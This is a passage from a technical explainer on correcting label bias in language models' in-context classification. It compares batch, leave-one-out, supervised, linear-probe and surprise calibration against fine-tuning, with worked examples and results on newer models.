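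Ranks don't show how much worse the classifications became, and a 90% share is extreme. But the result matches the arithmetic, so a practitioner with very uneven classes may do better with no correction than with this one.

Milder imbalance may also explain the losses on PaLM 2. Four of the thirteen tasks have clearly uneven classes. About 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases, about 63% of those in QQP are not duplicates, 62% of the answers in BoolQ are Yes, and one of the three classes in CB is rare. Without demonstrations, batch calibration lowered accuracy by more than a rounding error on these four tasks and no others, by 2.5 to 17.9 points. The two largest losses on PaLM 2-L were on MRPC and QQP. The learned strength, which can undo an excessive correction, helped most on CB, MRPC and QQP.

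Batch calibration can still improve accuracy when the classes in the batch are uneven. With one demonstration per class, it raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on all four of these tasks, including by 32.5 points on CB. Even a poor estimate of the prompt's bias can help if that bias is much larger than the error from the uneven classes.

Prototypical calibration should be less sensitive to skew, because the centre of a cluster doesn't depend on how many texts it contains. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-XL on two datasets, varying the share of positive examples in the unlabelled texts across nine levels. Accuracy was highest with balanced sets, but even with the most uneven sets it was higher than with contextual calibration. The method still needs enough texts from the rare class to form a cluster, so the single hostile review in the table above would not be sufficient.

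As with the earlier corrections, anyone who knows the real class frequencies can multiply them back in. With $f(y)$ for the frequency of class $y$ and $\bar P(y)$ for its average probability in the batch, the rule becomes

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)\, f(y)}{\bar P(y)}$$

For the skewed reviews, the class frequencies are 5/6 and 1/6. Using them lowers the threshold from 0.752 to 0.377, which makes all six answers correct. If a model's average probabilities already match the class frequencies, the two factors cancel, and the rule does not change its answers.

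With two labels, one can also sort the texts by score and label the top share Positive, here five out of six. This works equally well with probabilities or log-odds, but it gives every batch the known proportions of labels, so it suits large batches better than small ones. A third option is to estimate the average from a small labelled sample by averaging first within each class and then across classes. For the skewed reviews, this gives a threshold of 0.571, which again classifies all six correctly.

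If the class frequencies are unknown, the batch average alone can't reveal them. An average of 0.75 for Positive could come from a biased prompt or from a batch in which three quarters of the reviews are favourable. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes another correction, gives its assumption that classes are equally common as its main limitation. It notes that this assumption often fails in practice and that frequencies are hard to estimate from a few labelled examples and an unlabelled test set. Labelling even 50 randomly chosen texts would help. If 45 were favourable, the estimated share would be 90% with a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to show that a threshold based on equal classes would be badly wrong.

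## Calibration fitted on labelled examples

The corrections so far give a wrong prior when their reference, such as "N/A" or the average text in a batch, isn't neutral. Labelled examples can reveal the class frequencies, and even a few also let one check each correction's predictions against the right answers and choose the correction that works best.

For two labels, calibration can be as simple as sorting the labelled reviews by the probability the model gives Positive and picking the threshold that misclassifies the fewest. The methods below differ in what else they fit and in how many labelled examples they need. Two need only the demonstrations already in the prompt, while another used up to 15,000 extra examples.

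### Leave-one-out calibration

Reif and Schwartz suspected that dummy inputs work badly on instruction-tuned models because such models rarely meet placeholders or random words during tuning. Their own correction, leave-one-out calibration, estimates the label prior from the demonstrations instead:

1. Remove one demonstration from the prompt and keep the others in their original order.
2. Put the removed text where the test input would go, and record the label probabilities.
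3. Do the same for every other demonstration.
4. Average the probabilities over the demonstrations that share a label, then average those averages.
5. Divide the label probabilities of each test input by the result.

If $p^i(y)$ is the probability of label $y$ for the $i$-th demonstration's text, and $D_\ell$ is the set of demonstrations with label $\ell$, the estimated prior is

$$\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \frac{1}{|D_\ell|} \sum_{i \in D_\ell} p^i(y)$$

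If a demonstration stayed in the prompt while the model classified it, the model could copy the label from the prompt. Every demonstration would then get a probability near 1 for its own label. Averaging over the two classes would give a prior of about 0.5 for each label, however biased the model was.

Averaging within each label first, as in BiasScore, keeps an uneven mix of labels in the demonstrations from looking like bias. Suppose a prompt has three Positive demonstrations and one Negative, and the model gives Positive a probability of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on the Positive texts and 0.55 on the Negative one. The label averages are 0.85 and 0.55, so the estimated prior for Positive is 0.70, compared with a plain average of 0.775.

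Removing a demonstration also changes the bias the method is trying to measure. In this example, the model classifies the hostile text using three Positive demonstrations, so 0.55 is probably too high. With equal numbers of each label, the distortion should mostly cancel, because removing a Positive demonstration leaves Negative in the majority and vice versa.

Reif and Schwartz tested the method on their 279 tasks. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, it beat contextual and domain-context calibration by a wide margin in classification performance and on the two bias measures. With 4 demonstrations, it was often about as good as the better of those two calibration methods. The remaining RSD was considerable, so some tasks kept a strong bias.

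They also compared leave-one-out calibration with LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. For Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, they trained LoRA on 16 additional labelled examples per task. Leave-one-out calibration used only the labels in the prompt, but it nearly matched LoRA's performance and left less bias by both measures. It needs one extra model run per demonstration, so a prompt with eight demonstrations needs eight extra runs, compared with 20 for domain-context calibration.

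### Can a correction reverse the model's answers?

Gundem and colleagues object that all such corrections only shift the model's decision boundary. Their alternative, supervised calibration, works on the log-odds of each label against a reference label, numbered 0:

$$m_c(x) = \log \frac{P_M(c \mid x, C)}{P_M(0 \mid x, C)}, \qquad L_c(x) = w_c\, m_c(x) + b_c$$

The reference label has a score of zero, and the predicted label is the one with the highest score. Supervised calibration fits both the intercept $b_c$ and the slope $w_c$, while correcting the label prior adjusts only $b_c$ and leaves $w_c$ at 1.

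A negative slope can help when the model tends to give the wrong class higher scores. Suppose the log-odds of Positive are −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5 for three favourable reviews, and 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for three hostile ones. A threshold alone can get at most three of the six right, and only by giving every review the same label. A slope of −1 gets all six right because it reverses the sign of each score.

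With two labels, the slope adds only reversal to the decision rule. If $w$ is positive, $wm + b > 0$ is equivalent to $m > -b/w$, an ordinary threshold. With three or more labels, positive slopes can also change the answers, because they set the weight of each label's evidence.

To fit the slopes and intercepts, Gundem and colleagues build smaller prompts from the demonstrations and have the model classify the ones left out. Four demonstrations give 12 ordered prompts of two, each with two texts left to classify, which makes 24 predictions for the fit. But these all come from the same four texts, so they contain much less information than 24 separate examples would.

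Two safeguards limit overfitting. A penalty discourages corrections that give the same text different label probabilities under different small prompts. A constraint keeps the slope and intercept close to their uncorrected values if the model did well on the left-out demonstrations. With two labels, it allows a negative slope only if the model got fewer than half of those predictions right. A model with 60% accuracy has about a 17% chance of getting fewer than half of eight independent texts right, so the constraint will sometimes allow a reversal that makes predictions worse.

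They tested three instruction-tuned models on nine datasets, with five draws of demonstrations and 256 test texts per dataset. For the runs with four demonstrations, they left out the two datasets with more than four classes. The averages were:

| Model | Demonstrations | Macro-F1: uncorrected / batch / supervised | Accuracy: uncorrected / batch / supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 4 | 53.5 / 67.7 / 68.7 | 68.0 / 74.7 / 70.6 |
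| Llama-2 7B | 4 | 67.6 / 68.7 / 71.3 | 72.9 / 74.1 / 73.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 72.2 / 68.6 / 72.8 | 77.0 / 73.2 / 75.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 8 | 47.0 / 60.9 / 69.6 | 60.3 / 68.6 / 72.3 |
| Llama-2 7B | 8 | 60.8 / 60.5 / 68.7 | 66.6 / 66.6 / 71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 61.9 / 60.2 / 72.8 | 68.3 / 66.4 / 75.5 |

With eight or sixteen demonstrations, supervised calibration had the best average accuracy and Macro-F1 for all three models. With four, it led on Macro-F1 but not on accuracy. Four demonstrations can be far too few to fit the calibration well. On TweetEval-hate, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 56.9% to 42.3% with four demonstrations, but raised it from 60.9% to 70.4% with eight.

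Gundem and colleagues' main evidence for reversal comes from SST-5, a set of film reviews graded on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. With eight demonstrations, Qwen2's accuracy was 24% both uncorrected and with each label-free correction, but 44% with supervised calibration. They attribute the improvement to a negative slope. For "negative" against "very negative", the average fitted slope was −0.19 and the average intercept was −1.29.

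These numbers are weak evidence of a useful reversal. They put "negative" above "very negative" only when $m$ is below −6.8, where the model favors "very negative" by almost 900 to one. The fitted rule therefore depends little on the model's preference between these two labels and nearly always ranks "very negative" higher. The averages could hide clearer reversals in some of the five draws. Shifting the prior also had some success on this dataset. Contextual calibration reached 50% accuracy with Llama-2 and 54% with Mistral, compared with 46% and 49% for supervised calibration, although its Macro-F1 was much lower.

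Supervised calibration also uses far more computation than the other methods. It averages its predictions over as many as 24 small prompts for each of up to five prompt sizes, so with eight demonstrations each test input takes roughly a hundred model runs. Averaging alone reduces the effect of the demonstrations' order, and the label-free methods in the comparison didn't have this advantage. When the researchers fixed the slopes at 1, the method still beat the label-free corrections, though by less. This suggests that much of the gain doesn't depend on fitting the slopes, but the test doesn't show how much comes from the fitted intercept and how much from the averaging.

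### Linear probe calibration

With a separate set of labelled texts, one can fit a more flexible correction. Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, run the few-shot prompt on each labelled text and record the label probabilities $p$. They then fit a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ so that

$$\tilde p = \mathrm{softmax}(A p + b)$$

gives the right labels as much probability as possible. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Contextual calibration uses only the diagonal entries of such a matrix. Fitting the other entries allows the probability of one label to count as evidence for another. If a model often answers Book for texts about writers, for example, a high probability for Book can count partly towards Artist.

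With two labels, this is again a threshold on the probability of Positive, with the option of reversing it. The extra flexibility matters only with more than two labels, and the number of parameters grows from 6 for two labels to 210 for fourteen.

The method typically needs 10 to 100 labelled examples besides the demonstrations. With GPT-2-XL and four demonstrations, accuracy on most of the datasets tested stopped improving before 30 extra examples, and five were enough on Subj, where the task is to separate objective from subjective sentences. But Abbas and colleagues considered up to 300 examples and tuned the learning rate separately for each experiment. Choosing such settings well also takes labelled examples, so in practice the method needs more of them than the fit itself uses.

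Someone with ten spare labelled texts could also just add them to the prompt. Abbas and colleagues compared the two uses with GPT-2-XL, starting from four demonstrations:

| Dataset | Ten more demonstrations | Ten more demonstrations and contextual calibration | Ten texts used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 68.9 | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| TREC | 35.9 | 43.5 | 45.9 |
| Subj | 69.3 | 61.9 | 72.9 |

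Fitting the calibration was also the best use of the ten texts when the prompt already had eight demonstrations, although on TREC it beat contextual calibration by only 0.8 points. GPT-2-XL is a small model from 2019, and newer models may benefit more from extra demonstrations.

The main experiment covered seven text datasets. These are the average accuracies before and after linear probe calibration:

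| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 47.8 → 60.2 | 43.3 → 60.3 | 48.1 → 63.1 | 47.2 → 61.5 |
| GPT-J | 43.1 → 64.6 | 55.6 → 70.3 | 62.8 → 72.2 | 69.7 → 76.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 54.3 → 70.2 | 68.5 → 75.9 | 74.5 → 80.5 | 79.4 → 81.2 |

It also had a higher average than contextual calibration in all twelve settings. For Llama-2 13B, the gain over the uncorrected model shrank from 15.9 points with no demonstrations to 1.8 points with eight, so there was little left to correct in the predictions of a stronger model with a good prompt.

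Fitting on labelled examples can also improve calibration in the older sense of matching confidence to accuracy. Abbas and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for GPT-J without demonstrations. On SST-2, contextual calibration widened the gap from 0.06 to 0.20, while linear probe calibration narrowed it to 0.05. On DBPedia, linear probe calibration narrowed it from 0.27 to 0.05.

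If the labelled texts are a random sample of those the classifier will handle, the fit already accounts for class frequencies, so there is no need to multiply them in afterwards. If the texts were chosen to include equal numbers of each class, the fit treats the classes as equally common. Leave-one-out calibration always does this, because it gives every class the same weight.

### When every input has its own demonstrations

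Many systems choose demonstrations that resemble the text to be classified, so every input gets a different prompt with a different bias. A fixed correction works poorly for these prompts, and re-estimating the prior for each one takes a lot of computation. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* proposes predicting each prompt's bias from the run that classifies the input.

The method uses the fact that a language model assigns probabilities at every position in its prompt. Just before each demonstration's label, it has a probability for every label name, based on that demonstration's text and the demonstrations before it. If $e_j$ is the text of the $j$-th demonstration, $y_j$ its label and $D_{j-1}$ the earlier demonstrations, the surprise is

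$$-\log P(y_j \mid e_j, D_{j-1})$$

A label with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.3. Under the Bayesian argument for majority-label bias, an unexpected label should move the prior further than a predictable one.

For each demonstration, the method records one number per label. The correct label gets its surprise, the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which is positive. Every other label gets the natural logarithm of its probability, which is negative. Suppose the correct label is Negative, and the model gave Negative a probability of 0.2 and Positive 0.8. The method records 1.61 for Negative and −0.22 for Positive.

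A small recurrent network then processes these numbers one demonstration at a time. It keeps a running summary, which it updates after each demonstration, and converts the final summary into an adjustment $a_y$ for each label. The corrected score is

$$\log P(y \mid x, C) + a_y$$

The network is trained on labelled texts, each with its own demonstrations, to give the right labels a high probability, while the language model stays fixed. The network still only shifts the label prior, so it can't reverse the model's answers, but the shift differs from prompt to prompt. Because the network processes the demonstrations in order, it can also learn a bias towards or away from recent labels.

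The test used eight datasets and three demonstrations per input, selected by a word-overlap search. Average accuracy rose from 74.11% to 78.70% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 77.42% to 80.96% for the 7B model. Half of the 7B model's total gain came from MNLI, where its accuracy rose by 14.1 points. On the other seven datasets, its accuracy rose by an average of 2.0 points.

Linear probe calibration, which applies one fixed correction per dataset, reached 76.77% and 79.62% with the same number of training texts. Adapting the correction to each prompt therefore added another 1.9 and 1.3 points. With ten demonstrations, on the four datasets that the researchers considered hardest, the advantage was only 0.5 points. The method can also reduce accuracy when the prompt is very short. On SST-2, it lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 2.0 points with one demonstration and 2.3 with two.

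Surprise seems to contribute less than the method's name suggests. In one experiment, the researchers replaced every number with +1 or −1, leaving the network only the demonstrations' labels and their order. This lowered the 3B model's accuracy by 0.8 points on SST-2, 0.4 on MRPC and 0.9 on QNLI, but raised it by 0.7 on MNLI. The full method had gained 4.3 points on MRPC and 5.3 on QNLI, so most of that gain didn't depend on how surprising the labels were.

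The training sets had between 1,564 and 15,000 labelled texts, and each text takes one run of the language model. By the paper's count, training on $M$ texts and classifying $T$ takes $M + T$ runs, while estimating a new prior from three dummy inputs per prompt takes $3T$. Surprise calibration therefore takes fewer runs only if $T$ is more than half of $M$. For RTE, with 2,490 training texts and 277 test texts, it took 2,767 runs, compared with 831 for the dummy inputs. A smaller training set might be enough, since accuracy on RTE stayed above the uncorrected model's over a wide range of sizes.

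### Calibration or fine-tuning

Anyone with thousands of labelled texts could fine-tune the model instead. The comparison on Qwen2.5 has no fine-tuned model in it, so it can't show that surprise calibration is a good use of that many labels. The methods' requirements differ widely:

| Method | Labels beyond the demonstrations | What it fits | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | None | A label prior | One per demonstration |
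| Supervised | None | A slope and an intercept per label | Roughly 100 per test input, with eight demonstrations |
| Linear probe | Usually 10 to 100 | A matrix and a vector | One per labelled text |
| Surprise | 1,564 to 15,000 | A small recurrent network | One per labelled text |
| LoRA, as Reif and Schwartz used it | 16 | Small matrices inside the model | Five training passes over the labelled texts |

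Learning the strength of batch calibration, a single number, took 128 labelled examples per class, which seems like a lot compared with the 16 examples used for LoRA.

The two tests of LoRA give very different impressions of how well it works. Reif and Schwartz found that 16 examples were enough for it to improve performance considerably in every setting they tried. Abbas and colleagues trained it on 120 examples and report that adding linear probe calibration raised accuracy by a further 29.3%. But Abbas and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000015, while Reif and Schwartz used 0.002, more than a thousand times higher. LoRA probably learned very little at the lower rate, so most of the improvement from calibration may reflect poor training rather than a limit of fine-tuning.

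Fine-tuning isn't necessarily slow. Reif and Schwartz needed 18 hours to run a 7B model on their whole set of tasks. LoRA training added eight hours, or less than two minutes per task. Calibration took between half an hour and two hours for the whole set.

Even with more labels, a fitted correction can't recover a distinction that the model's label probabilities don't contain, because it works only with those probabilities. With 5,428 training texts, surprise calibration raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the word-meaning task WiC only from 57.1% to 58.3%. Fine-tuning could in principle learn the distinction, because it changes how the model processes the text.

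Calibration is still useful when only the label probabilities are available, since LoRA requires access to the model's weights. It also suits systems that run many small tasks on one shared model, where keeping separate trained weights for each task would be a burden. With no spare labels and at least eight demonstrations, leave-one-out calibration is the easiest of these methods to try. With a few dozen extra labels, a linear probe is also reasonable. With hundreds of labels and access to the weights, calibration should first be compared with a fine-tuned model.

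## Whether the corrections help on newer models

Most of the evidence for calibration comes from the people who invented each method, and most of it is from models released by 2023. Other groups have since tested three of the methods on newer models. Contextual and domain-context calibration, which use dummy inputs, often do nothing or make the bias worse. Batch calibration usually helps when the classes are balanced, though it failed in a study of computer logs.

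### Dummy inputs

The largest independent test is the 279-task study by Reif and Schwartz, which covers both dummy-input methods on open models from 2023. Contextual calibration with the original three dummy inputs gave little or no improvement over the uncorrected models. It could lower the performance of instruction-tuned models, and it made their label bias substantially worse. It also made some base models more biased.

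Domain-context calibration did better. It reduced bias in many settings, and it could raise performance substantially with few or no demonstrations, where the uncorrected models performed badly. But on instruction-tuned models with eight or more demonstrations, it mostly did neither. Fei and colleagues had found gains with eight demonstrations on the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, but only on three tweet tasks with a large domain-label bias. The average over 279 tasks presumably includes many whose vocabulary favours no label.

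The choice of tasks may also have made dummy inputs less effective. "N/A" replaces the entire input, so in a multiple-choice task it probably removes the options along with the question. A model's preference between A and B may be different when no options are attached to those letters. Reif and Schwartz themselves suspect that instruction-tuned models were rarely trained on anything like a dummy input.

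*Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* tests contextual calibration in a harder setting, where each text has its own three demonstrations and therefore its own label prior. The researchers estimated the prior separately for every prompt. The paper reports that, across eight datasets, contextual calibration lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 1.29 points and raised that of the 7B model by 0.78. Batch calibration raised the two models' average accuracy by 2.40 and 1.41 points, respectively.

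The results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Contextual calibration improved accuracy on MNLI and reduced it on QNLI. In both tasks the model compares two texts, so the false match between two "N/A"s can't fully explain the difference. MNLI probably had more bias to remove, and when the bias is large, even a rough estimate of it can help. Surprise calibration, which also only shifts the label prior, raised the 7B model's accuracy on MNLI by 14.1 points.

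Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, tested contextual calibration on labels that form a scale, such as review ratings from very negative to very positive. They used the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B on five datasets, with 200 test texts from each and three draws of five demonstrations per class. They ran each text twice with numeric labels, once with 1 as the most negative rating and once with the numbering reversed, and counted how often the meaning of the answer changed.

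If a model favours the number 4 whatever the text says, the meaning of its answer will change when 4 switches from "positive" to "negative". With contextual calibration, such changes rose by 3.3 points from 12.7%, even though the method estimates a separate prior for each numbering and so ought to reduce them. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points from 55.6%. The standard deviations were 4.6 and 4.7 points, so this is weak evidence of harm, but there is no sign of a benefit.

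One possible reason is that "N/A" has a right answer on such a scale. It expresses no opinion, so it is neutral, and an instruction-tuned model may well label it that way. The correction then treats a sensible answer as a bias. Suppose "N/A" gets a probability of 0.60 for "neutral" and 0.10 for "negative", and a bland review gets 0.70 and 0.15. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 1.17 for "neutral" and 1.50 for "negative", so the review is relabeled negative. In two of the five datasets, the task is to judge whether a post is hateful or offensive, and an empty post has an obvious answer there too. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

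### Averages over real inputs

Batch calibration avoids that problem because it uses real texts. Seleznyov and colleagues tested it on 52 tasks with two to four possible answers, using eight Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each task, they compared ten prompts that had the same two demonstrations and differed only in formatting, such as capitalization, spacing, or whether the options were labelled with letters or Roman numerals.

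Batch calibration raised average accuracy in all eight models. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst formats, by a statistically significant amount in six of the eight. This would be expected if a change of format mostly shifts the label prior, since batch calibration subtracts a separate average for each format. LoRA fine-tuning on varied formats raised accuracy much more, but it significantly narrowed the gap in only one model. Batch calibration lost its advantage over plain prompting once a single class made up 90% of the texts.

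A more practical task gave a much worse result. *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) asked models whether five consecutive lines of a computer log showed an anomaly. It tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B on 150 incidents from each of four kinds of log, and half the incidents were anomalous. The prompt had no demonstrations, the same two every time, or three similar labelled incidents retrieved for each query.

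They called a configuration degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the incidents anomalous. The table counts the degenerate configurations, out of eight for each type of prompt:

| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Two fixed demonstrations | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three retrieved incidents | 0 | 2 | 0 |
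| Total (of 24) | 11 | 10 | 12 |

The classes were perfectly balanced, which should be the best case for batch calibration, but the method can still fail if the scores are lopsided. Suppose 130 incidents have log-odds of 1 in favour of "anomalous" and 20 have log-odds of −9. The average, which becomes the threshold, is −0.33, so the 130 stay above it and the model still labels 87% of the incidents anomalous. Patel and colleagues don't give the batch size or formula, so it is hard to tell whether this happened here.

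Counting degenerate configurations is also a coarse measure, because a correction that cut a model's share of anomalous answers from 99% to 86% would count as no improvement. The paper doesn't report accuracy after calibration.

Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed label prior can't reproduce the benefit of retrieval, which left no configuration degenerate. But retrieval also made the models much better at the task. On two of the four kinds of log, F1 was between 0.88 and 0.94 with retrieval and between 0.51 and 0.73 without demonstrations. An accurate classifier will label about half of a balanced test set anomalous even if it still has some label bias. The comparison still shows that better demonstrations can help more than a correction.

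Guo and Yuan report the best results for batch calibration. Three of their five models were diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions over several steps instead of writing one token after another. The other two were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. In 45 of 86 conditions with eight demonstrations, a model gave nearly every text the same label. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of these. Batch calibration rebalanced the predictions in all 45 and restored accuracy in 36.

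The count of 36 conditions is more informative than the count of 45, because putting the threshold at the average score usually leaves about half the scores on each side, even if they are pure noise. In the other nine conditions, the scores were unrelated to the text after the average was subtracted, so moving the threshold couldn't help. Other corrections of the same kind also failed on eight of those nine.

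The test favoured batch calibration because each condition had 200 texts and equal class sizes. Many label names were deliberately odd, such as "wet" and "dry" for film reviews, so collapse should be less common in ordinary use, although four of the five models also collapsed with "positive" and "negative" in the main comparison. One couldn't have worked out the corrections from word counts, because the models collapsed towards the more common label name in only 7 of the 14 cases where one name was at least 2.5 times as common as the other.

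### Why a correction can stop helping

A correction replaces the model's bias with the error in the estimate of that bias. Let $b$ be the amount that the prompt adds to every text's log-odds of Positive, and $\hat b$ the estimate that the correction subtracts. If the two classes are equally common and their scores spread out in the same symmetric way, with a single peak, the correction improves accuracy only when

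$$|b - \hat b| < |b|$$

For a bias towards Positive, $\hat b$ must therefore lie between 0 and $2b$. This range narrows as the bias shrinks, so a smaller bias requires a more accurate estimate.

Suppose the average log-odds of favourable and hostile reviews are 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and the estimate is always wrong by 1:

| Bias in the log-odds | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
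|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 92% |
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 92% |

The same correction gains 17 points on a strongly biased model but loses 4 on a mildly biased one. This could explain why domain-context calibration helped Reif and Schwartz's models when there were few demonstrations but stopped helping instruction-tuned models at eight. By then, errors were spread more evenly across classes in most of the models.

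Strong models gain less even from a perfect estimate. If the class averages in this example were 8 apart instead of 4, a bias of 2 would lower accuracy by only about one point, because few texts would have scores near the threshold. Zhao and colleagues had already observed this with GPT-3 on SST-2.

With batch calibration, uneven classes add to the error in the estimate, which can then outweigh a mild bias.

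Newer models can still be strongly biased. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, for example, gave nearly all texts the same label for 7 of Guo and Yuan's 20 label pairs. Whether a correction helps depends on how large the bias is on the task at hand compared with the likely error in estimating it, and a model's release date is a poor guide to either.

### When a service returns no label probabilities

All of these corrections need the probability of each label, which closed models don't always return. Access varies by service and model, so it is worth checking the exact model's documentation before building a classifier that relies on a correction.

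Losing the probabilities can cost accuracy even before any correction. Seleznyov and colleagues compared picking the most probable label with letting the model write its answer, always taking the most likely next token. The ± figures are two standard deviations across prompt formats:

| Model | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, most probable label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% ± 32 | 66% ± 3 |
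| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% ± 11 | 63% ± 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63% ± 14 | 67% ± 4 |

Written answers varied more with the format in all eight models. This may be partly because a model writing freely can produce something that isn't a label, which the researchers marked as wrong.

When a service returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, a label missing from the list needs a stand-in value, and a bad choice can ruin the correction. Wang and colleagues, who kept the top 20 tokens, set a minimum of $10^{-10}$ for the dummy-input probabilities before dividing by them. If a label is missing from the list for "N/A" and counts as zero, this minimum applies. A label with a probability of only 0.001 for a real text then gets a score of ten million and becomes the prediction. The lowest probability on the list is a safer stand-in, because the missing label can't have a higher one. If the lowest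 is 0.0005, the label's score is 2.

Voting across prompt formats doesn't require access to a model's probabilities. Seleznyov and colleagues tested it with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of their tasks, taking the most common answer for each text across several formats. The average gap between the best and worst formats fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, while accuracy stayed almost the same. Both models were already much less sensitive to format than Llama 3.1 8B, whose gap on these tasks was 16.1 points.

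Voting removes only the biases that differ between formats. A model that leans towards Yes in every format will also lean towards Yes in the vote, and a model that always answers Yes has no gap between formats. A smaller gap between formats therefore doesn't prove that label bias has fallen.

Counting the predicted labels is a more direct check. Patel and colleagues did this for Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran once through Anthropic's interface on the same balanced logs:

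| Logs | Labelled anomalous, no demonstrations | Labelled anomalous, with retrieval | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGL (supercomputer) | 92.0% | 56.7% | 0.70 → 0.94 |
| Thunderbird (large cluster) | 86.0% | 58.7% | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| HDFS (file system) | 11.3% | 24.0% | 0.26 → 0.34 |
| OpenStack (cloud) | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0.22 → 0.34 |

Without demonstrations, the model labelled 51.8% of the incidents across all four kinds of log as anomalous, almost exactly the true share, so the total alone would not have shown a problem. A batch average over mixed inputs has the same weakness because opposite biases can cancel, so labels should be counted separately for each kind of text.

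Llama-3.1-70B leaned in the same direction as Claude Haiku 4.5 on all four kinds of log. The logs' vocabulary could be the cause, which would make this a domain-label bias. But a low count can also result from missing evidence. In the HDFS logs, the lines that reveal an anomaly may be scattered, so five consecutive lines can leave them out, and answering "normal" is then a reasonable mistake.

Retrieval improved F1 on all four kinds of log without using any probabilities. It raised the cost from $0.94 to $2.15 per 1,000 incidents because the prompts were longer. It also needs a store of labelled incidents to search.

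If only the totals matter, for example the share of favourable reviews this month, a small labelled sample can correct them without changing any single answer. Let $t$ be the share of favourable reviews that the model labels Positive, $f$ the share of hostile reviews that it labels Positive, and $q$ the share of all new reviews that it labels Positive. The real share of favourable reviews $\pi$ then satisfies

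$$q = \pi t + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{q - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the model labels 95% of the favourable reviews in the sample Positive, and 30% of the hostile ones. If it then labels 56% of a new batch Positive, the estimated share of favourable reviews in that batch is (0.56 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 40%. The sample has to resemble the new reviews, and the estimate becomes very noisy when the model's Positive rates for favourable and hostile reviews are close together.

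None of these six studies applied contextual, domain-context or batch calibration to a closed model. Three of them (Seleznyov et al., Patel et al. and Wang et al.) included closed models from 2025 or 2026 but ran the corrections only on open ones. Zhao et al., Fei et al. and Zhou et al. did correct closed models, but only GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and PaLM 2. Extending their results to the closed models of 2026 would be a guess.

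### Models that reason before answering

A model that writes out its reasoning first creates a different difficulty, even if the service returns every probability. The probability that a text gets label $y$ is now an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, C)\; P(y \mid x, C, r)$$

The corrections need the left-hand side, but the label's probability at the end of one answer is only the last factor, for one particular $r$. The reasoning has usually determined the label by then, so this probability is close to 0 or 1.

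Dividing by a label prior does almost nothing when the model has already written out reasoning that settles the answer. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so the review is favourable", and the model then gives Positive a probability of 0.999. Even with a strong prior of 0.8 for Positive and 0.2 for Negative, the corrected scores are 1.25 for Positive and 0.005 for Negative. If label bias influenced the answer, it did so earlier, while the model was generating the reasoning.

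To estimate the left-hand side, one can run the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often each label comes out. This also works for ordinary models when the service hides the probabilities. If 14 of 20 runs give Positive, the estimate is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.10. A hundred runs reduce the error to about 0.05. The prior needs estimating only once per prompt, but every text to be classified needs its own runs, so using twenty samples per text takes twenty times as many runs as using one.

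Estimating a label's prior by counting how often it appears is least reliable for rare labels. A label that never appears in 20 runs could still have a probability of up to about 14%, but its estimated prior would be zero, and the correction can't divide by zero. Adding one to every label's count avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on that added one. Sampling at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) below 1 also exaggerates the model's preferences, so a label with a true probability of 0.60 appears in more than 60% of runs on average.

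Some models' answers hardly vary between samples. Wang and colleagues had ten hosted models rate 200 film reviews twice, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave every review the same rating both times, while DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its rating on 16% of them. For a model as consistent as Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in this test, most probabilities estimated by sampling would be 0 or 1, which would give little information about which reviews are near the threshold.

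A model can reason at length before giving a short answer. All ten models in that test returned a single digit, but five of them generated more than 100 hidden tokens first, and Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 512. The researchers had asked for minimal reasoning from three of those five. The service reports the total number of tokens, so comparing that total with the length of the visible answer shows whether a model generated hidden tokens.

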